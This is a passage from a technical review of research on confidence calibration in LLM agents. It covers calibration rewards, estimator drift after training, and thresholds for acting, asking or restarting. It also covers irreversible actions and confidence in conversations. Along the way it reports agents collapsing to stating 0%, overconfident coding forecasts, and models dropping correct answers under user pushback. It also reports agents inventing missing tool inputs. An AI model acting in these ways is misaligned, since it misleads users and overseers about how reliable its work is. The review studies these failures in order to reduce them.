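The 7B agent kept its accuracy on Natural Questions but lost 16 points on SimpleQA-verified. Damani and colleagues saw no such loss with the same reward. In theory, the reward never favours a wrong answer, but an honest attempt at a question the agent has a 10% chance of getting right earns only 0.01 on average, compared with 0.07 when $\lambda=1/3$. A gain of 0.01 may be too small to learn from, especially once the agent has begun to state 0%.

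The margin-separated reward maintained the 3B agent's accuracy and reduced its ECE from 0.528 to 0.303. The Brier score again equalled the ECE, so this agent probably also stated values close to 0% or 100% most of the time. If so, its confidence was in effect a yes-or-no verdict that was wrong for about 30% of the questions. The results for $\lambda=1/3$ were nearly the same, as expected from the algebra if the weights were equal.

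Xuan and colleagues also compared their training with temperature scaling, which reduced ECE only to 0.500. But they fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to labelled answers, so the comparison doesn't show that training calibrates better than recalibration. The rise in AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699 is better evidence for training, since rescaling can't produce it.

The improvement carried over to new questions. Xuan and colleagues report that it also carried over from the stored copy of Wikipedia to live web search, with accuracy within a percentage point of the baseline's. For code, they trained a separate agent with the margin-separated reward. Its ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024, where its AUROC was 0.548.

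### Training on the outcome of the whole task

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast at each step whether the whole run would succeed, using a method called outcome-grounded calibration. The agent makes six attempts at a task and, with every action, states its confidence that the attempt will succeed. The final outcome $Y$, 1 or 0, then becomes the label for every step of that attempt. In the main version, a step with confidence $c$ earns

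$$r=1-(c-Y)^2+0.4\,c(1-c)$$

plus a small bonus for the right format. The training signal for each step adds the attempt's success, relative to the average of the six attempts, to the step's reward, relative to its own average. The last term of the reward keeps the agent from stating only 0% or 100%.

Hathidara trained the agent on household tasks in ALFWorld and tested four versions of the reward on 128 tasks left out of training. The success rate stayed at 19% to 20%, so these agents didn't give up as the 3B search agent had. ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115.

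Much of that improvement again comes from average confidence moving closer to the success rate. Failed runs are longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, while the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. Forecasting 5.7% at every step would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054. Over the first three steps, about 20% of which belonged to successful runs, the trained agents' Brier scores were about 3% to 12% lower than a constant forecast's.

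The extra term in the reward also causes some of the remaining error. If the true chance is $p$, the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting $(p+0.2)/1.4$, which is too high for every $p$ below 50%. At the average rate of 5.7%, this report is 18%, close to the agent's average stated confidence of 16%. The two versions that instead rewarded spread around the group's average had an ECE of about 0.05.

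Training improved the ranking early in the run, raising AUROC at the first step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. But the gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 after it, and the paired comparisons showed no improvement. The trained confidence could still be useful for choosing tasks. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49% before training.

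In a separate experiment, Hathidara trained on recorded runs from household tasks, text games and online shopping. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.517 to 0.681 on household tasks, from 0.578 to 0.722 on text games and from 0.462 to 0.850 on shopping. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better on household tasks (0.787) and text games (0.855) but worse on shopping (0.799). The exact form of the confidence reward mattered little on the shopping task, where six forms gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882.

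The evidence of transfer covers only new tasks of the same kind. For the text games, Hathidara retrained the agent, which shows that the method can be reused but not that an agent's learned confidence works in a new environment. Forecasts for attempts at the same game improved over the first three steps, but an agent trained only to use the right format scored about as well. In live shopping, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded, too few for a useful test.

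### Does a correction survive further training?

Developers keep training their agents, and a correction fitted to one version may fail on the next. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted several confidence estimators to runs by Qwen2.5-3B, then applied them unchanged to a version of the model trained to search through reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions, HTC's AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.675. The AUROC of MICE, which compares a model's early layers with its final output, fell from 0.773 to 0.559.

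MICE loses AUROC partly because the trained model reasons differently. Ren and colleagues picked questions where both versions of the model had the same search results and the same final answer, then replaced the trained model's reasoning with the old model's. This recovered 44% to 52% of the AUROC that MICE still lost on those questions.

Stability changed less. If the model gives the same answer again when asked to repeat only the last part of a run, that answer is more likely to be right, both before and after training. Ren and colleagues use this to adapt an estimator without new labels:

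1. Stop each run just before the final answer and sample five short answers. Measure how many match the original answer, how concentrated they are, and how far the most common one leads the next. This adds about 0.8% to the tokens used.
2. On about 1,500 labelled runs of the old model, train a scorer on these three measures, the model's activations and statistics such as the number of tool calls. Then fit a curve that turns scores into probabilities.
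3. Collect unlabelled runs of the new model. Rank them by stability and by how well their sampled answers agree with the old model's.
4. Train a small linear correction that moves the scores towards this ranking, with a penalty for moving them far. Leave everything else unchanged.

These are the averages for the new model on four sets of factual questions:

| Estimator, fitted on the old model | AUROC | ECE |
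|---|---|---|
| HTC | 0.640 | 0.218 |
| Logistic regression on the three stability measures | 0.680 | 0.078 |
| Full scorer, without adaptation | 0.704 | 0.065 |
| Full scorer, with adaptation | 0.721 | 0.069 |

Most of the advantage over HTC comes from the stability measurements, which even a simple regression can use. The adaptation adds 0.017 to AUROC and makes ECE slightly worse. It also needs enough runs to compare. Average AUROC was 0.716 with 64 unlabelled questions but 0.631 with only two, well below the result without adaptation.

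Ren and colleagues also fitted the scorer on TriviaQA and tested it on three other datasets. AUROC fell from 0.800 on TriviaQA to 0.748 on Natural Questions, 0.677 on Bamboogle and 0.621 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The scorer did better than the other methods they tested, but its AUROC on Bamboogle and 2WikiMultiHopQA was modest, and its ECE on Bamboogle was 0.204. The method also worked for a Llama model and a larger Qwen model after they retrained the scorer for each.

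All five sampled answers start from the same search results, so a misleading page can produce five matching wrong answers. The method also depends on a short final answer, which takes about nine tokens to resample. An agent that edits files or changes a booking has no short answer to resample, and repeating its last actions could change the result.

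## When should an agent ask, stop or start again?

To turn a confidence score into a decision, an agent also needs to know what success and failure are worth. The threshold for running a tool call, $c/(1+c)$, assumed that a success is worth 1. If an action gains $B$ when it succeeds and loses $C$ when it fails, and declining costs nothing, the same reasoning makes acting worthwhile when the chance of success $p$ is high enough:

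$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If $B$ and $C$ are both 1, the threshold is 0.5. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.77 will act, expecting to gain 0.54 per attempt on average. If its true success rate is 0.22, it will lose an average of 0.56 instead. The 0.77 and 0.22 are Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast for its finished patches and its actual success rate in Kaddour and colleagues' coding test. Overconfidence changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the true chance and the estimate. If a failure lost a quarter of what a success gained, the threshold would be 0.2, and the agent would be right to act despite its error.

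An agent can also ask the user a question or start again. Suppose this costs $k$ and raises the chance of success from $p$ to $p'$. For an agent that would otherwise act, it is worthwhile when

$$(p'-p)(B+C)>k$$

Low confidence alone is therefore not a good enough reason to ask. Asking what the user meant may help a lot when an agent is 30% sure because the user left out a date, but it helps little when the agent is 30% sure because the task is hard.

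### Do models act on their own estimates?

Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding tasks, one at a time. Each offer was a contract that paid $1 for working code and cost $1 for code that failed. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Because half of the tasks were too hard, accepting every contract would earn zero on average, the same as declining them all. A model that knew in advance which tasks it would complete could earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

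The researchers then looked for a cut-off in stated confidence above which the model accepted offers and below which it declined them, allowing a different cut-off for each amount the model had won or lost so far. These cut-offs matched nearly all the decisions. They were above the break-even point of 50%, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. A model that accepts only at 80% or more behaves as if losing a dollar mattered four times as much as winning one. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, and did badly because the estimates were too high.

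Another possible cause of the high cut-offs is the prompt, which included instructions to decline any contract the model wasn't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model that followed these instructions would look risk-averse even if its only goal was to maximize average profit. A model that accepts nearly every offer can also pass the rationality test easily, because a very low cut-off fits its decisions.

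Experience of failure helped some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to earn about nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved greatly, mostly without getting much better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. The formula for average profit shows how this is possible:

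$$\text{profit per offer}=\tfrac12\,(\text{share of feasible tasks accepted}-\text{share of infeasible tasks accepted})$$

A model that accepts everything earns zero. If it instead accepts 70% of the feasible tasks and 30% of the infeasible ones, it earns 20 cents per offer without changing how it ranks the tasks. Sonnet 3.5's stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, so a developer who watched only the stated chance would have missed most of what the model learned.

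### Reflecting during a run

Declining is an option before a task begins. Once a run is under way, low confidence can trigger a second look at the next action. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, call their version of this AUQ. It has four steps:

1. With every action, the agent states its confidence and explains its doubts. Both stay in the text that it reads at later steps.
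2. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent holds the action back. It samples three new proposals, each in response to a prompt to address those doubts.
3. Each proposed action gets a score, which is the sum of the confidences of the samples that chose it, divided by three. The agent takes the action with the highest score.
4. If even that score is below the threshold, the agent reads the full record of the run instead of only the latest steps, and reflects again.

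Suppose the agent samples "open the drawer" twice, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and "open the fridge" once, with 0.95. The drawer scores 0.57 and the fridge 0.32. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent would go on to step 4.

AUQ raised success from 63.6% to 74.3% on the household tasks in ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on the shopping tasks in WebShop. Sampling several answers and voting, without reflection, reached 69.5% and 37.1%, so more than half of the gain may come from sampling alone. Reflection also raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones. The paper uses "delusional confirmation" for the worst cases, in which the agent convinces itself that a bad plan is good.

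### Restarting after a run

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's confidence after the agent finishes the task. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the agent starts again, for up to ten attempts in all. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the system returns the most confident answer. Ou and colleagues use separate questions to set the threshold, choosing the lowest value above which answers are more accurate than average by a chosen percentage.

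In the simplest version, each attempt starts from scratch. In another, BrowseConf-Neg, the agent sees its earlier low-confidence answers and must give a different one. These are the percentages of correct answers on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, with the average number of attempts in brackets:

| Method | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
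|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8 (1) | 38.0 (1) | 29.5 (1) | 51.1 (1) |
| Majority vote | 47.5 (10) | 50.5 (10) | 36.7 (10) | 59.9 (10) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2 (10) | 53.3 (10) | 38.7 (10) | 59.9 (10) |
| Restart from scratch | 52.1 (3.8) | 51.6 (2.3) | 41.3 (5.7) | 59.2 (3.4) |
| BrowseConf-Neg | 54.5 (3.9) | 54.0 (2.4) | 41.8 (5.7) | 54.3 (3.7) |

Restarting did about as well as weighted voting and used roughly a quarter to a half as many attempts. On the Chinese questions, DeepSeek did worse with BrowseConf-Neg, which has a rule against repeating an answer, than with a plain restart. DeepSeek's first attempt was right more than half the time on those questions, so the rule may have excluded some correct answers.

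The plain restart also gives evidence on whether confidence recognises bad attempts or only hard questions. Suppose a fresh attempt at a question is right with probability $s$, and the threshold lets through a share $a$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If the attempts are independent and the agent repeats until an answer passes, the chance that this answer is right is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-s)\,f}$$

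With $s=0.3$, $a=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, this is 63%. If confidence reflected only the difficulty of the question, $a$ and $f$ would be equal and the result would still be 30%. The 18-point gain for gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp therefore suggests that its final confidence distinguishes right attempts from wrong ones at the same question, which most early failure predictors could not do.

### Why restarting won on web research

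Li and colleagues tested AUQ and BrowseConf-Neg on two models, using the same three question sets as in their test of forecasts during web research. Under AUQ, the agent reflected whenever its confidence fell below 80%. Under BrowseConf-Neg, it restarted when its final confidence was below 90%. They counted every step, including reflections and repeated runs. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy in all six combinations of model and question set, and accuracy kept rising with each further attempt allowed.

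One reason is that confidence barely predicted failure mid-run. It predicted failure much better at the end, when 95% of runs with confidence below 80% had failed, although this cut-off flagged fewer than half of all failures. The researchers also point out that these agents already switch paths without prompting, so a reflection may add little or interrupt a search that would have recovered.

The two methods differ in both the timing and the kind of help, since one has the agent reconsider a step while the other has it make a new attempt. Restarting agents at the halfway point, or letting them reflect only on a finished answer, would show whether timing or the kind of help matters more. In Li and colleagues' version of AUQ, the agent also keeps reflecting until its stated confidence passes the threshold or the steps run out. This could favour unfounded confidence, because reflection raises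 confidence most in failing runs.

### What if the agent can't undo its actions?

An agent doing web research can start again because its searches don't change anything. Starting again doesn't undo a payment to the wrong supplier, and an agent that attempts a payment ten times may pay ten times. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the world, which a program can reverse only in part.

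*Can You Undo It?* (2026) divides actions into those that can be exactly reversed, those that can only be compensated for (such as with a refund), those that are difficult to recover from and those that are irreversible. It argues that an agent should be allowed to act alone only if it has, besides an undo command, a record of the earlier state, permission to restore it and a recovery path that someone has checked. Restoring the earlier state must also not destroy later work, and the action must have had no irreversible effects elsewhere.

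Coding falls between web research and payments in how easily an agent can start again. If the agent works on a copy of the files, a program can discard the copy and restart when the agent finishes with low confidence. This might work well on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, where final confidence helped predict whether the agent had succeeded, but Li and colleagues didn't test restarts there.

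An agent has to check an irreversible action before taking it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues for abstaining before the action because an early mistake can limit every later correction. AUQ has an advantage here because it holds back a doubtful action before it takes effect, and its gains came from settings where actions move objects or buy a product. The results on web research therefore don't show that restarting is better for agents whose actions have lasting effects.

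### Is the action doubtful, or the request?

An agent told to buy "a shirt" may be unsure because many shirts look suitable or because the user didn't give a size. A single confidence score combines both kinds of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) asks the agent to rate its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request separately at each step. The request uncertainty runs from 0 (every detail is there) through 0.5 (at least one choice is open) to 1 (critical details are missing). At 0.5 or above, the prompt requires the agent to ask for clarification.

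Matsnev tested this on altered versions of WebShop and ALFWorld. In half of the shopping tasks, the request lost details such as colour and kept only the product type and price. In half of the household tasks, it lost either the object or the place to put it. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full one. F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. These are averages over five models, calculated from Matsnev's results, with a row added for an agent that always asks:

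| Method | Shopping: F1 | Right decisions | Task success | Household: F1 | Right decisions | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 10.0% | 0.39 | 58% | 41.2% |
| One score, kept in memory | 0.21 | 29% | 7.9% | 0.50 | 63% | 41.1% |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 49% | 10.3% | 0.68 | 68% | 37.3% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | – | 0.67 | 50% | – |

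On household tasks, separating the two kinds of uncertainty raised F1 by 73% over a single score and by 36% over a score kept in memory. The share of correct decisions is a better measure, because an agent that always asked would have nearly the same F1. That share rose by 10 percentage points over the single score and by 5 over the score kept in memory.

In the shopping task, none of the methods did better than chance. With the score kept in memory, DeepSeek-v3.2 asked for clarification on 43 of the 50 complete requests but only 9 of the 50 incomplete ones. It may have asked more about complete requests because a long list of requirements can rule out every product, whereas any shirt satisfies a request for a shirt.

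Better questions didn't clearly lead to more finished tasks. The fall in success on household tasks comes entirely from DeepSeek, which dropped from 54.0% to 22.9%. Across all five of Matsnev's benchmarks, including three without altered requests, average success fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.8% with memory and 27.0% with separate uncertainties. Matsnev attributes this to "capability dilution", in which the model uses its limited reasoning to assess uncertainty instead of doing the task. With about 2,500 runs per method, a drop of 1.6 points could be due to chance. GPT-5.1 had a larger drop on REAL, a set of simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%. Every method included a request for some form of confidence, so the full effect of such requests on success remains unknown.

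Training may avoid part of this cost. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply $u$ raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer $y^*$:

$$r=\log p(y^*\mid x,u)-\log p(y^*\mid x)$$

This is close to the $p'-p$ in the rule for asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise has the agent ask only when it expects the reply to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. Agents usually err by asking too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier tests in which ten models asked too rarely, especially later in a conversation, and in which agents made up missing tool inputs.

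### How confidence changes during a conversation

A calibrated forecast may move up or down as evidence arrives, but its expected change is zero. If a model could predict that its confidence would rise, it should already be more confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found that confidence rose steadily during 60 debates between ten models. After each of three speeches, both sides privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so these estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the first speech and 83.3% after the last, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides finished at 75% or higher.

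When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%. Each model stated its confidence just after its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. This may have made its position look stronger, but a calibrated model would allow for the speech it hadn't read yet.

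User pressure has a similar effect when models answer factual questions. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) let three models answer and then sent a message arguing against the answer. The ECE of token-probability confidence rose by 0.04 to 0.20 in all nine combinations of model and dataset, including from 0.064 to 0.264 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. The model often replaced a right answer with a wrong one and gave the new answer a high probability.

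The researchers trained a small network on the model's activations to correct this, and it reduced the second figure to 0.023. But the Brier score over the whole conversation fell only from 0.222 to 0.200. The network was trained to predict the average accuracy of answers with similar token probabilities at the same turn. A network that did this perfectly would only rescale the token probabilities separately for each turn, so the method mainly improves calibration.

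In a cooperative conversation, confidence should rise as the user supplies useful information. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave models a series of clues to a hidden object or city and measured confidence after each one. They compared the usual signals with the probability a model assigned to "True" when asked whether the clues were enough to show that its answer was the only correct one. Asking about sufficiency is useful because an early guess can be correct by luck while many other answers still fit the clues.

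When Llama-3.1-8B guessed cities, confidence based on sufficiency rose much more consistently as clues accumulated than the other signals did (rank correlation 0.69, against 0.38 for the next best). It was also better at distinguishing real clues from empty exchanges. But agreement among samples was better calibrated on three of the four datasets. A developer might therefore use sufficiency to decide when the agent should stop asking, and agreement among samples to estimate whether its answer is right.

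### Does stated confidence help the user?

A person who reads an agent's confidence has to make the same kind of decision as the agent, and faces their own consequences for being wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested about 200 people, who rated their confidence in their decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. They were more confident when the AI system's certainty was high (5.9) than when it was low (5.6). Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference (5.8 compared with 5.7). People's confidence followed the system's certainty more closely than its accuracy, but this doesn't show whether their decisions got better or worse.

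*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated statements may mislead users and lists their effect on trust as an open question. It proposes comparing an agent's own statements with reliability estimates based on its past behaviour.
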